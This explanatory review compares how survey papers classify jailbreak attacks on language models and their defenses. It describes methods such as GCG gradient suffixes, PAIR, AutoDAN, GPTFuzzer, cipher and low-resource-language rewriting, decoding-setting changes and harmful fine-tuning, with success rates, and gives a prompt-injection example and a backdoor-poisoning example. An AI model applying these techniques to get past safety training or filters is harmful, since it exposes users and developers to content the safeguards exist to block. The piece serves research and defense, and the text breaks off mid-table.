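# How Survey Papers Classify Jailbreak Attacks on Language Models and the Defenses Against Them

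## What a jailbreak is and what surveys can sort by

A jailbreak is an attack that makes a safety-trained language model produce output, or take actions, that its safety rules forbid. Users began trading jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The early ones were written by hand, and many asked the chatbot to play a character without restrictions. Since 2023, researchers have published programs that find jailbreaks automatically, along with defenses against them. The literature is now large, and *SoK* (Feiyue Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tabulates 34 representative attacks and 20 defenses. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of security paper that organizes existing work and often tests it.) Survey papers classify the same methods differently, mostly because they use different criteria.

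### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, on a huge corpus, much of it from the internet. The corpus contains toxic and dangerous material, so the model can reproduce that too. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the next stage, in which people rank or score sample answers and further training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. This stage usually aims to make the model helpful, harmless and honest, and the training for harmlessness teaches it to refuse.

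Besides training the model, developers safeguard it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of the conversation that the user normally does not see, and with filters that flag or block dangerous inputs and outputs. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) also lists red teaming, in which testers attack a model so that its developers can train it against the weaknesses they find. Depending on the product, a jailbreak may have to get past several of these safeguards or just one.

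### The definition

Feiyue Xu and colleagues define a successful jailbreak in three steps:

$$P_j = T(P_{harm}), \qquad R = M(P_j), \qquad \mathrm{Judge}(R, P_{harm}) = \text{true}$$

Here $P_{harm}$ is a harmful prompt that the model $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation $T$ to it and submits the result, $P_j$, and the model returns a response $R$. A judge then decides whether $R$ fulfills the intent of $P_{harm}$. The judge does not look at $P_j$, because $T$ may have changed the wording so much that the intent is unrecognizable.

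Comparing the answer with the original request matters because a model can respond without giving the attacker what they asked for. Wei and colleagues give such cases a separate label, "unclear". In their example, a model asked how to make a bomb explains how to make a bath bomb.

The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another model. The choice affects the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack succeeds. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 matched the experts' verdict 88% of the time. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, matched it 76% of the time and missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. They still used Llama Guard because it seldom labeled a harmless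 answer a jailbreak and anyone can download it. That choice is reasonable, but success rates from papers that use different judges are not directly comparable.

The formal definition is also narrower than common usage. It covers attacks that rewrite the prompt, and Feiyue Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that retrain the model or write the beginning of its answer. Other surveys count some of these methods as jailbreaks.

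In prompt injection, an attack related to jailbreaking, someone hides instructions in content that a model processes, and the instructions redirect the model from its user's or developer's task. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two examples. In the jailbreak, a user named Alice manipulates her own prompt until a model breaks its safety rules and tells her how to build a bomb. In the prompt injection, Bob shops with the help of a language model in his browser, and Charlie, a dishonest seller, plants text on a product page so that the model will recommend the product. Charlie is a third party working against the user, and recommending a product breaks no safety rule. An attack can be both, since planted text may also push a model into forbidden behavior.

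### Five questions

A survey can sort attacks by the access they require, whether they change tokens or whole prompts, how they are made, and why they work. It can sort defenses by where they act.

Surveys can sort attacks by the attacker's **access** to the model. A white-box attacker sees the model's internals, a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and a gray-box attacker sees some further signals, such as output probabilities. These terms are also used in software testing. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain them in *GPTFUZZER* through fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program odd inputs until something breaks. A white-box tester studies the source code, while a black-box tester only watches what the program does.

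White-box access to a language model is useful to an attacker mainly because it provides gradients, which show how small changes to the input would raise or lower some quantity, such as the probability of a particular answer. Output probabilities are the model's estimates of how likely each possible next token is, and logits are the raw scores used to compute them. Both are less informative than gradients, but an attacker can still use them to tell whether one attempt came closer to succeeding than another.

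Surveys differ on the middle category, gray-box access. For Shayegani and colleagues, it includes an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Peláez-González and colleagues merge gray-box with white-box access, and Feiyue Xu and colleagues define only the two extremes. Building an attack can also require different access from using it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built attack texts with full access to small open models, then tried them on commercial models whose internals they could not see. The texts worked up to 84% of the time on the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 of that year, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude. A survey that sorts by access has to decide whether to classify such an attack as white-box or black-box.

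**Tokens or prompts.** The distinction between token-level and prompt-level jailbreaks goes back to Chao and colleagues. Token-level jailbreaks search over individual tokens and often end in unreadable strings. Prompt-level jailbreaks use meaningful language to trick the model. In 2023, prompt-level attacks took human labor and ingenuity, while token-level attacks took hundreds of thousands of queries. Chao and colleagues developed PAIR to automate prompt-level attacks. It uses one language model to write a candidate prompt and revise it based on the target's reply. On Vicuna, an open model of the time, PAIR succeeded for 88% of the test requests and needed about ten queries per success. The leading token-level attack succeeded for 56%, with a budget of about 256,000 queries per request.

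Readability has a practical consequence. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text, so gibberish scores high and ordinary prose scores low. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A filter that rejects prompts above some perplexity stops many token-level attacks with little computation but lets most prompt-level attacks through. But the split between token-level and prompt-level attacks combines the unit that the attacker changes with the readability of the result, and these can vary independently. The attack in *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) chooses one token at a time and still produces readable text.

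**How the attack is made.** People write some jailbreaks by hand. Others come from a search algorithm, a second language model, or a program that varies existing templates. A single method is usually easy to classify from its paper's method section, but some methods combine these sources. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in a different paper called *AutoDAN*, start from handwritten prompts, have a language model reword them, and run a search algorithm over the results.

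Surveys can sort jailbreaks by why they work. Most explanations start from Wei and colleagues, who propose two causes. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can force a choice between safety and the other aims. Role-play attacks do this by surrounding a harmful request with instructions the model has learned to obey. The second is *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual encoding or a rare language without having learned to refuse it in that form.

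Wei and colleagues then used the two causes to design new attacks and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, leading models in the spring of 2023. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts, including all 32 that came from the developers' own red teaming. In a control experiment, they replaced the wording that was supposed to create the conflict with harmless wording, and GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. These results are good evidence that the two causes help predict which attacks will work, but weaker evidence about what goes on inside a model, since Wei and colleagues could not inspect the safety training data and had to guess what it lacked. The account was still in use in 2026, when *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* restated both causes and tested the second by combining attacks that a model resists individually.

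Peláez-González and colleagues build their classification on this foundation. They describe the text a model has learned from as a set of overlapping regions. Competing objectives arise where the helpful and harmful regions of the alignment data overlap. Mismatched generalization arises in pretraining text that the alignment data doesn't cover. They add a third weakness, *lack of robustness*, which arises where training examples in the harmful region are so sparse that a small change to the input can defeat the refusal. A fourth category, *mixed attacks*, covers any method that combines at least two of the three weaknesses. It includes ten published methods, among them the attacks of Wei and colleagues.

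Such a scheme appeals to anyone who wants to repair models, because it sorts attacks by what needs fixing. But an attack's cause is harder to establish than the access it requires. Zhu and colleagues observe that their automatically generated texts seem to exploit both of Wei's causes, yet Peláez-González and colleagues file the method under lack of robustness alone. They put PAIR under competing objectives, but they put Tree of Attacks with Pruning under lack of robustness, although it is a similar method in which a language model also refines prompts against a black-box target. When they divide the robustness category further, they sort by access and readability instead of by cause.

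**Where a defense acts.** A defense can screen or alter the prompt before the model reads it, change the model itself, intervene while the model generates its answer, or check the answer before the user sees it. Someone who runs an application on top of another company's model can filter its inputs and outputs, but only a defender with access to the model's internals can retrain it or monitor how it processes a prompt.

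### Six methods as test cases

Four attacks and two defenses show how much depends on the choice of question.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack by Zou and colleagues, uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that the attacker can add to a request to make the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The string is usually gibberish.

Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN uses a genetic search that repeatedly keeps the highest-scoring prompts from a pool, then recombines and rewords them. It scores each prompt by the probability that the target model gives to an agreeing reply, so the attacker needs output probabilities but no gradients.

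The name AutoDAN can mislead anyone comparing surveys, because Zhu and colleagues gave it to a separate method, which uses gradients and builds a readable text from left to right. Both papers date from October 2023, both names allude to "Do Anything Now", a famous handwritten jailbreak, and both methods aim to get past perplexity filters. Peláez-González and colleagues list them as "AutoDAN (gen)" and "AutoDAN (grad)", a precaution worth copying. AutoDAN-Turbo, from 2024, is a third method.

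GPTFuzzer, from Yu and colleagues, applies fuzzing to jailbreaks. It produces variants of human-written templates, tries each variant on the target and keeps the ones that succeed. It needs only black-box access.

Jailbreaks that change the decoding settings differ from the others. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a separate decoding procedure uses them to pick one. The settings control, for instance, how often the procedure picks an unlikely token. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack by Huang and colleagues that changes these settings and succeeded against 11 models. The attacker need not change the prompt, so the attack is neither token-level nor prompt-level. It also does not fit the three-step definition. Peláez-González and colleagues place it under mismatched generalization,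 on the output side.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is a defense against attacks such as GCG. It relies on the fragility of GCG's strings, since changing a tenth of the characters could bring the success rate below 1%. The defense makes several copies of every prompt, changes random characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge marks which responses are jailbreaks, and the user receives a response that matches the majority verdict. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a fixed number of characters has changed, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic alternative. SmoothLLM is awkward to classify because it alters the input but bases its decision on the outputs.

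Llama Guard raises the same difficulty in a simpler form. It is a guard model, a separate model that checks the inputs or outputs of the one it protects. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained a small Llama 2 model to label text as safe or unsafe and to name the category of harm, such as criminal planning or self-harm. They gave it different instructions for users' prompts and models' responses, so a developer can place it before the protected model, after it, or both.

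## Yi et al. 2024: attacks by access to the model, defenses by prompt or model

Yi and colleagues published their survey in July 2024 because, in their view, earlier surveys had classified attacks but not the defenses against them. Their classification tree divides attacks by what the attacker can see of the target model, recognizing only white-box and black-box access, and divides defenses by whether they work on the prompt or the model. Each branch then divides by technique, which gives six classes of attack and eight of defense. Most of the tree's problems come from switching from access to technique, since a technique does not always need the access that its branch implies.

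### The six classes of attack

The white-box branch begins with gradient-based attacks, in which the attacker uses the model's gradients to optimize a string and attaches it to the request. GCG is the standard example. Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN is also in this group, although its strings are readable. These methods had trouble with the best-defended models of the time. On Llama-2-chat, for example, this AutoDAN succeeded at most 35% of the time.

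Logits-based attacks suit an attacker who can see the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, but perhaps nothing else. Some use the scores to improve a prompt. Others change which tokens the model picks, for instance by forcing it to pick one it ranked low. Yi and colleagues classify the attack that changes decoding settings as logits-based.

In fine-tuning-based attacks, the attacker trains the model further on harmful examples until it stops refusing. In a 2023 experiment, training on 100 examples for an hour on one GPU made safety-trained models far easier to jailbreak. Even mostly harmless training data can weaken a model's safety.

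In template completion, the first of the black-box classes, the attacker embeds the harmful question in a larger text for the model to complete. Yi and colleagues name three sub-types. Scenario nesting wraps the question in a story or in a routine task such as filling in a table. Context-based attacks give the model examples of the behavior the attacker wants, and they work better with more examples. With up to 128 examples, they succeeded nearly 80% of the time on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. Code injection disguises the question as something like a program.

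Prompt rewriting means putting the request into another natural or artificial language. The attacker may encode it in a cipher or translate it into a low-resource language, which has little training text. Yi and colleagues explain why both work by pointing to gaps in the training data, much as Wei and colleagues do with mismatched generalization. In a 2023 test, translation into low-resource languages raised the share of prompts that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Yi and colleagues also count genetic algorithms as a sub-type of prompt rewriting, and they put GPTFuzzer and Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN in that sub-type.

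The last class is LLM-based generation, in which a large language model (LLM) writes the attack prompts. It includes PAIR, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, and systems in which several models divide the work of writing, translating and evaluating.

### The eight classes of defense

Yi et al. divide prompt-level defenses into three classes. Prompt detection looks for signs of an attack, mainly high perplexity, and blocks the prompt. It works well against GCG but also blocks many harmless prompts. Prompt perturbation alters the prompt to try to break the attack. This class includes a method that erases parts of a prompt and checks whether what remains is harmful, as well as SmoothLLM and defenses that add protective text to the prompt. System prompt safeguards put the protection into the model's standing instructions. They require few resources and apply to many attacks, but an attacker can design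 a prompt to defeat them.

Two of the model-level classes are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Good examples are expensive to collect, and too many of them make the model refuse safe requests. RLHF trains the model on people's preferences, and developers already use it to teach models to refuse.

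Gradient and logit analysis uses signals from inside the model. One method flags a prompt whose gradients are similar enough to the model's safety-critical parameters. Another makes harmful tokens less likely by mixing in a safer model's scores during generation. In refinement, the model reviews the request or its own draft answer and corrects itself. Proxy defense uses a separate model to do the checking, and Yi and colleagues place Llama Guard in this category.

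### The diagram that links the two sides

Yi and colleagues also drew a diagram of how the attack classes relate to the defense classes. A defense built against one attack sometimes stops others, which a tree alone cannot show. For example, they describe a defensive suffix that worked against both handwritten jailbreaks and gradient-based attacks such as GCG. They write that experiments in other papers have proved the links between classes.

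That is too strong for links between whole classes. The experiments tested particular methods, and methods in the same class can differ in the property that a defense depends on. GCG and Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN are both gradient-based, but a perplexity filter works well against GCG and not against AutoDAN. The diagram also gives no success rates. It is safest to read a link as a report that some defense in one class has worked against some attack in the other. These results can also become outdated, because attackers respond to defenses. Yi and colleagues describe PRP, an attack designed specifically to get past guard models.

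### Attacks that do not fit their branch

Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN is the clearest misfit. Yi and colleagues classify it as a black-box attack, although they note that it scores prompts by the likelihood of the model's response. That matches their definition of a logits-based attack, which is a white-box class.

Yi et al. seem to have classified AutoDAN by its genetic search. But a genetic search only needs a way to score prompts, and the access it requires depends on where the score comes from. GPTFuzzer gets its score from a separate model that judges the target's written answers, so it really is a black-box attack.

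Two later papers, *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), instead describe AutoDAN as white-box. The latter does so even though it has a gray-box category, which would be the natural place for AutoDAN.

Yi and colleagues classify logits-based attacks as white-box, even though they introduce them as attacks for people who may lack "all white-box information". This makes sense if white-box means any access beyond text. *SafeBehavior* (2025), a defense paper that reuses their attack classes, makes this meaning explicit with the phrase "full or partial access". But this definition puts a customer who can see a few output probabilities in the same category as someone who has a complete copy of the model.

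The survey also applies its definition of logits-based attacks inconsistently. The definition describes constructing a prompt, but the class includes the decoding-settings attack, which does not construct one. An attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues searches at random and uses log-probabilities to decide which changes to keep. That makes it logits-based under the survey's definitions, but the survey lists it as gradient-based.

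Fine-tuning also doesn't require seeing the model's internals, because a company can let customers retrain a model through its own service without showing them the weights. One attack in this class, by Zhan and colleagues, removed protections from GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI keeps secret.

The classes in the black-box branch overlap. AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer count as prompt rewriting, but they produce ordinary prose, not text in another language. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and then nests it in a scenario, so it fits two categories, but Yi and colleagues file it under scenario nesting. They acknowledge that attackers increasingly combine language models with other techniques, including genetic search, but they give no rule for classifying such attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) cites Yi and colleagues for how it divides attacks, and files both ReNeLLM and GPTFuzzer as LLM-based.

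### Several definitions of the defense split

Yi and colleagues define the split between prompt-level and model-level defenses inconsistently. Their introduction bases it on whether a defense modifies the protected model. At the start of their discussion of defenses, they say that prompt-level methods adjust the prompt, while model-level methods leave the prompt unchanged and fine-tune the model. Shortly afterwards, they define the split by access to the model, with prompt-level defenses for someone who can reach neither the weights nor the output logits and model-level defenses for someone who can read and change the weights.

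The table applies the tests of modification and access to all eight classes.

| Class | Filed as | Modifies the protected model? | Needs its weights, gradients or logits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt detection | Prompt-level | No | No |
| Prompt perturbation | Prompt-level | No | Usually not |
| System prompt safeguard | Prompt-level | Usually not | Usually not |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Model-level | Yes | Yes |
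| RLHF | Model-level | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient and logit analysis | Model-level | No | Yes |
| Refinement | Model-level | No | No |
| Proxy defense | Model-level | No | No |

Only two of the five model-level classes, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, pass both tests. Yi et al. note that gradient and logit analysis does not update the weights and that refinement needs no extra fine-tuning. One method they class as refinement adds an analysis of the user's intention to the prompt, which sounds like a prompt-level defense.

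Proxy defense fits the model-level category worst, since one of the advantages Yi and colleagues list is that it doesn't depend on the protected model. When Llama Guard checks a user's request, it performs prompt detection. They mention it at the start of their discussion of prompt detection but later classify it as a proxy defense.

There are exceptions among the prompt-level defenses too. Wang and colleagues put a secret string in the system prompt, so Yi and colleagues call their defense a system prompt safeguard. But the string works only because the developer has fine-tuned the model to behave safely when it sees the string, which modifies the model and requires access to its weights. The defense is meant to keep the model safe even if someone later fine-tunes it on harmful data. Among the perturbation methods, the defensive suffix in the earlier example is also an exception, because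 it comes from an optimization that uses gradients.

A more generous reading is that model-level defenses rely on what a model can do, whether or not anyone has retrained it. Yi and colleagues hint at this when they write that such defenses exploit "the robustness of the LLM itself". The model-level category would then include refinement and, at a stretch, Llama Guard, but it would also include SmoothLLM, which depends on the protected model's responses. Yi and colleagues make SmoothLLM look more purely prompt-level than it is by describing it as selecting a final prompt, when it actually selects a response.

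### The case for the tree

Despite these problems, access is a sensible place for a defender to start, because it determines who can mount an attack. A company that releases a model's weights has to expect fine-tuning attacks. A prompt filter won't stop them, since attackers run the model themselves and can leave the filter out. A company whose service returns only text and offers no fine-tuning can rule out attacks that use its model's gradients directly, but it still has to consider attacks that someone builds on an open model and then transfers to the company's model.

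Luo and Han measured how well such attacks transfer. They allowed 15 attempts per harmful request and counted a request as successful if any attempt worked. GCG succeeded for 15% of requests on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. With no attack, 7% and 5% of requests succeeded, so GCG helped the attacker little on GPT-4o and not at all on Claude Sonnet 4. But Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack reached 44% on Claude Sonnet 4. A company that hides its model's internals can therefore worry less about many white-box attacks, but it can't dismiss all of them.

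The tree is also easy to learn. Each class has a one-line definition and a few well-known examples, so a newcomer can place GCG or PAIR correctly without knowing about the hard cases. For teaching, this may matter more than classifying those cases consistently.

### Later use

*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, a beginner-friendly survey from April 2026, adopts both top-level splits and all fourteen classes from Yi et al. It describes the splits as common in survey papers, but the only survey it cites for this is Yi et al. Each class is explained with an everyday comparison. For example, the survey compares proxy defense to a second teacher who checks every answer before the student assistant gives it.

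The beginners' survey also fixes one of the definitions. It lists "additional guard models" among the ways to strengthen a model, so the definition of model-level defenses covers Llama Guard. But it adds to the confusion about AutoDAN by citing Liu and colleagues' paper twice, once under gradient-based attacks, next to Zhu and colleagues' paper, and again under genetic algorithms. A reader could easily conclude that one method belongs to both branches.

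Other papers reuse parts of Yi et al.'s taxonomy. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) retains the three prompt-level classes but separates logit-based and training-time defenses from model-level alignment. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, summarize the taxonomy but group defenses into prompt-level, model-level and output evaluation, a separate category for checks on a model's answers. Luo and Han also classify attacks by access to the model but sort defenses by their stage in the pipeline.

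*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) uses the access split to identify a gap in research on diffusion language models, which produce text by refining a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Earlier attacks on these models needed either the scores from the intermediate steps or control over parts of the generation. The paper cites Yi and colleagues, among others, for classifying both kinds of access as white-box, and concludes that fully black-box attacks on diffusion models remain largely unexplored.

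## Xu et al. and Chowdhury et al. 2024: sorting by how an attack is made and by type of threat

Unlike Yi and colleagues' survey, two others from 2024 do not start from the attacker's access to the model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, sort attacks mainly by how an attacker makes them, then test some of them against defenses. Chowdhury, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down the Defenses*, treat jailbreaks as one of three types of threat, next to prompt injection and data poisoning. (Zihao Xu led the first survey. Feiyue Xu, who led the 2026 systematization, is a different person.)

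### Xu et al.: three classes of attack

Xu and colleagues list 21 attacks. Eleven are *generative*, meaning an algorithm or a second language model produces the prompts as the attack runs. These include GCG, Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, PAIR and Tree of Attacks with Pruning. Seven are *template* attacks, in which the attacker puts the harmful question into a ready-made text. This class also includes attacks that change the model's decoding settings. The other three exploit *training gaps*, areas that safety training did not cover well enough. Two of them translate requests into low-resource languages, and the third overloads the model's reasoning.

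The first two labels describe how an attack is made, but "training gaps" describes why one works, and is close to what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization. One attack can therefore fit two classes. For example, Xu et al. put Wei and colleagues' attacks under templates, although some of them exploit the same kind of gap by encoding the request in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

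The distinction between generative and template attacks is also blurry. AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer both start from templates that people wrote, and Xu and colleagues use the same example to illustrate AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and a collection of 78 handwritten templates. Changing the decoding settings is classed as a template attack but involves no template. Its only similarity to the others in that class is that the attacker can prepare everything in advance.

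The survey also compares the classes on five traits: complexity, specificity to one model, ease of use, ease of fixing and the resources needed to run them. Generative attacks rank as the most complex and need the most resources, since they take many rounds. Template attacks are the easiest to use, and they are easy to fix because developers can add known templates to the safety training. Training-gaps attacks need the fewest resources and are the most specific to one model, since each model has its own safety training.

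These rankings are partly guesswork. Xu et al. present them as based on their analysis and experiments, but they didn't test any training-gaps attacks. "Easy to fix" describes what a developer could do, which may differ from what developers did. The 78 templates had been public since May 2023, yet for every test question, at least one still worked on a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

### Three classes of defense

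*Self-processing* defenses use only the protected model, for instance by wrapping the user's question in a reminder to behave safely. *Additional helper* defenses use a separate algorithm or model, such as a perplexity filter. *Input permutation* defenses alter the prompt and run the model on it several times. SmoothLLM is in this last class. Xu and colleagues describe it as dropping random parts of the prompt, but it changes characters instead.

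The four traits for defenses are autonomy, computation required, adaptability and comprehensiveness. Self-processing needs the least outside help and usually the least computation. RAIN, in which the model evaluates its own text while writing it, is an exception because it is very slow. Input permutation requires the most computation because of its repeated runs, and Xu et al. consider it the narrowest class, useful mainly against attacks like GCG. They rate additional helpers as the most comprehensive class and expect these defenses to improve as developers update the helpers.

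These defense classes are more consistent than the attack classes because they all describe what a defense relies on. But they leave out safety training, which is strange because Xu et al. credit Llama-2's safety training for its resistance to attack in their experiment.

### Did the class of an attack predict its success?

Xu and colleagues ran nine attacks on Vicuna, Llama-2-7b and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all models from 2023. They used 60 harmful questions, ten from each of six categories, and counted an attack as successful on a question if any attempt produced a harmful answer. To identify harmful answers, they used a small classifier trained on human-labeled examples, which was right 92% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4. The table gives the share of questions on which each attack succeeded.

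| Attack | Class | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | Generative | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| PAIR | Generative | 80% | 95% | 73% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | Generative | 63% | 83% | 38% |
| AutoDAN (Liu et al.) | Generative | not run | 70% | 13% |
| GCG | Generative | not run | 55% | 28% |
| Wei et al.'s attacks | Template | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 78 templates | Template | 100% | 100% | 83% |
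| Changed decoding settings | Template | 5% | 90% | 72% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | Template | 5% | 10% | 0% |

An attack's class was a poor predictor of its success rate. On GPT-3.5, two template attacks succeeded on every question and the other two on 5%. Even a single method could be strong on one model and weak on another, as changing the decoding settings succeeded on 90% of questions on Vicuna and 5% on GPT-3.5. Xu et al.'s conclusion that template attacks are notably effective holds only for particular templates. On average, generative attacks succeeded more often than template attacks on GPT-3.5 (81% against 53%) and slightly more often on Vicuna (81% against 75%), but less often on Llama-2 (39% against 64%). The generative average on GPT-3.5 is higher partly because the two weakest generative attacks could not run there.

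The attacks also made very different numbers of attempts per question, with 385 for the 78-template attack and five for DeepInception. Because one success per question was enough, an attack can score well even if nearly all its attempts fail. On Llama-2, the templates succeeded on 83% of questions but in only 3% of attempts. Classifier mistakes could also inflate the score of an attack that makes so many attempts. Changing the decoding settings failed on GPT-3.5 despite 615 attempts per question, so a low number of attempts does not explain that failure.

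Formatting also affected the results. Llama-2's prompt format puts a marker at the end of the user's turn. When Xu et al. left it out, the share of successful attempts with the 78 templates rose from 3% to 14%, and every question yielded at least one success. The effect varied by template. One that asks the model to continue a text went from no successes to 274, apparently because the model treated the user's turn as unfinished, while some role-play templates succeeded less often. Two attacks in the same class, with nearly the same method, can therefore respond in opposite ways to a change that the classification doesn't cover.

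Grouping the attacks by access separated the results somewhat better. On both Llama-2 and Vicuna, the two attacks that Xu and colleagues label white-box, GCG and AutoDAN, did worse than every other attack except DeepInception, even though white-box attackers have more information about the model. But there were only two such attacks, and the experiment limited how long they could search. Generative attacks stopped at 75 steps per question, except GCG on Llama-2, which got 500 because 75 were too few for most questions. AutoDAN's developers also made significant changes to its code after the tests. The result is better evidence of what these two attacks could do with a limited search than of how white-box attacks perform in general.

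### The defenses in the same experiment

In the second half of the experiment, Xu and colleagues tested seven defenses against the prompts that had succeeded on each unprotected model. They also ran 805 harmless prompts to see how many each defense would wrongly block.

The best defense was Bergeron, in which a second language model monitors the first. On average it let through 11% of the attack prompts on Llama-2, 17% on GPT-3.5 and 29% on Vicuna, while accepting more than 98% of the harmless prompts on each. The next-best defense let through 34%, 48% and 41%. This ranking excludes Aegis, a filter that stopped almost every attack by blocking almost every prompt, including harmless ones. Bergeron's drawback is that its extra calls to a language model make it more expensive to run.

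The Llama-2 averages contain a small error. DeepInception never succeeded on that model, so there were no prompts to test the defenses with. Xu et al. record this as 0 out of 0, or 0%, and average it in as if each defense had stopped the attack completely. Without that entry, Bergeron's average rises from 10.8% to 12.2%, and the other defenses' averages rise in proportion, so the ranking stays the same. Xu et al. also give every attack equal weight when averaging, so on GPT-3.5, Bergeron's 31% against DeepInception, which comes from 13 prompts, counts as much as its 6% against 5,000 template prompts.

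Defense classes predicted results little better than attack classes did. A perplexity filter, also classed as an additional helper, stopped every GCG prompt on Llama-2 but let through 94% of PAIR's. On average, it let through 35% of attack prompts on that model, about the same as SmoothLLM, so the helper class's high rating depends heavily on Bergeron. Input permutation works against more kinds of attack than its rating suggests. On Llama-2, SmoothLLM let through none of the GCG prompts and only 10% of the prompts that had succeeded under changed decoding settings, probably because those attacks use a plain harmful question, which the model refuses when the defense reruns it under ordinary settings.

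Three of the seven defenses have no stated class: Aegis, OpenAI's moderation service and LLM Guard, an open-source tool unrelated to Llama Guard. All three look like additional helpers. The moderation service let through 82% to 93% of the attack prompts, so counting it as one would make that class look much less reliable. The tests included no self-processing defense.

### Chowdhury et al.: three types of threat

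Chowdhury and colleagues cover attacks on language models in general. Their taxonomy has branches for jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning. They define prompt injection broadly, as manipulating a model's behavior with malicious prompts. Data poisoning covers attacks through the data used to train or fine-tune a model.

Chowdhury et al.'s jailbreak branch mixes several criteria. One group contains attacks that refine a query step by step, such as PAIR, but also "Competing Objectives", which is one of Wei et al.'s two causes of jailbreaks rather than an attack. A cross-modal group includes both attacks through images and translation into low-resource languages. Xu et al. classify translation as a training gap, and Yi et al. classify it as prompt rewriting. Chowdhury et al. describe the group of universal attacks as adding specially chosen strings of characters to a query. This fits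 GCG, but the group includes Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which writes readable prompts.

The prompt injection category includes changing the model's objective, making it reveal its hidden instructions, and generating malicious content. It also includes ProAttack, even though ProAttack is a backdoor attack and the data-poisoning branch has its own group for backdoors. ProAttack manipulates training data so that a certain prompt later triggers the attacker's chosen behavior.

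A separate table compares eight papers on jailbreaks, seven on prompt injection and eight on data poisoning. It has separate columns for white-box, gray-box and black-box access, and a paper can be marked in more than one. Chowdhury et al. mark GCG as both white-box and black-box, which is reasonable for an attack that transfers from open models to closed ones. They mark Zhan et al.'s fine-tuning of GPT-4 as gray-box and black-box, which describes an OpenAI customer's access better than Yi et al.'s white-box label does. Recording access as a property of each attack, instead of using it as the first division in a tree, avoids several of the misfits in Yi et al.

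### People and programs, outside and inside

Chowdhury and colleagues also divide attacks under all three threats into human and automated ones. They describe human attacks as slow and hard to scale, and automated ones as scalable. Their human examples include a study that collected 6,387 malicious prompts from the internet, two of which succeeded 99% of the time on the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also count the attack that changes decoding settings as human red teaming, presumably because people chose its 600 harmful prompts, but the attack itself consists of varying the settings, which a program can do.

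AutoDAN appears under both prompt injection and automated attacks. The two labels are compatible because the first refers to the type of threat and the second to how the attacker makes the prompt. The description under automated attacks cites Liu and colleagues and mentions their genetic algorithm, but it wrongly calls the method "gradient-based", which is true only of the other AutoDAN, by Zhu and colleagues.

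Chowdhury et al. divide defenses into external ones, which filter inputs or outputs without retraining the model, and internal ones, which train it. The internal defenses are supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and context distillation. In context distillation, the developer tells the model to be a safe assistant, then trains it to answer the same way without that instruction. This split is clearer than Yi et al.'s split between prompt-level and model-level defenses. Llama Guard is plainly external, but RAIN has no obvious place because it works inside the model's own generation and involves no training.

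Chowdhury et al. subdivide external defenses by the type of attack each is meant to stop, placing SmoothLLM among defenses against gradient-based jailbreaks and Llama Guard among defenses against manual ones. This grouping suits SmoothLLM better than Llama Guard, which is a classifier that looks for harmful content and can catch it whether a person or a program wrote the prompt.

The two surveys treat the six test cases as follows.

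| Method | Xu et al. | Chowdhury et al. |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Generative | Jailbreak; automated attack |
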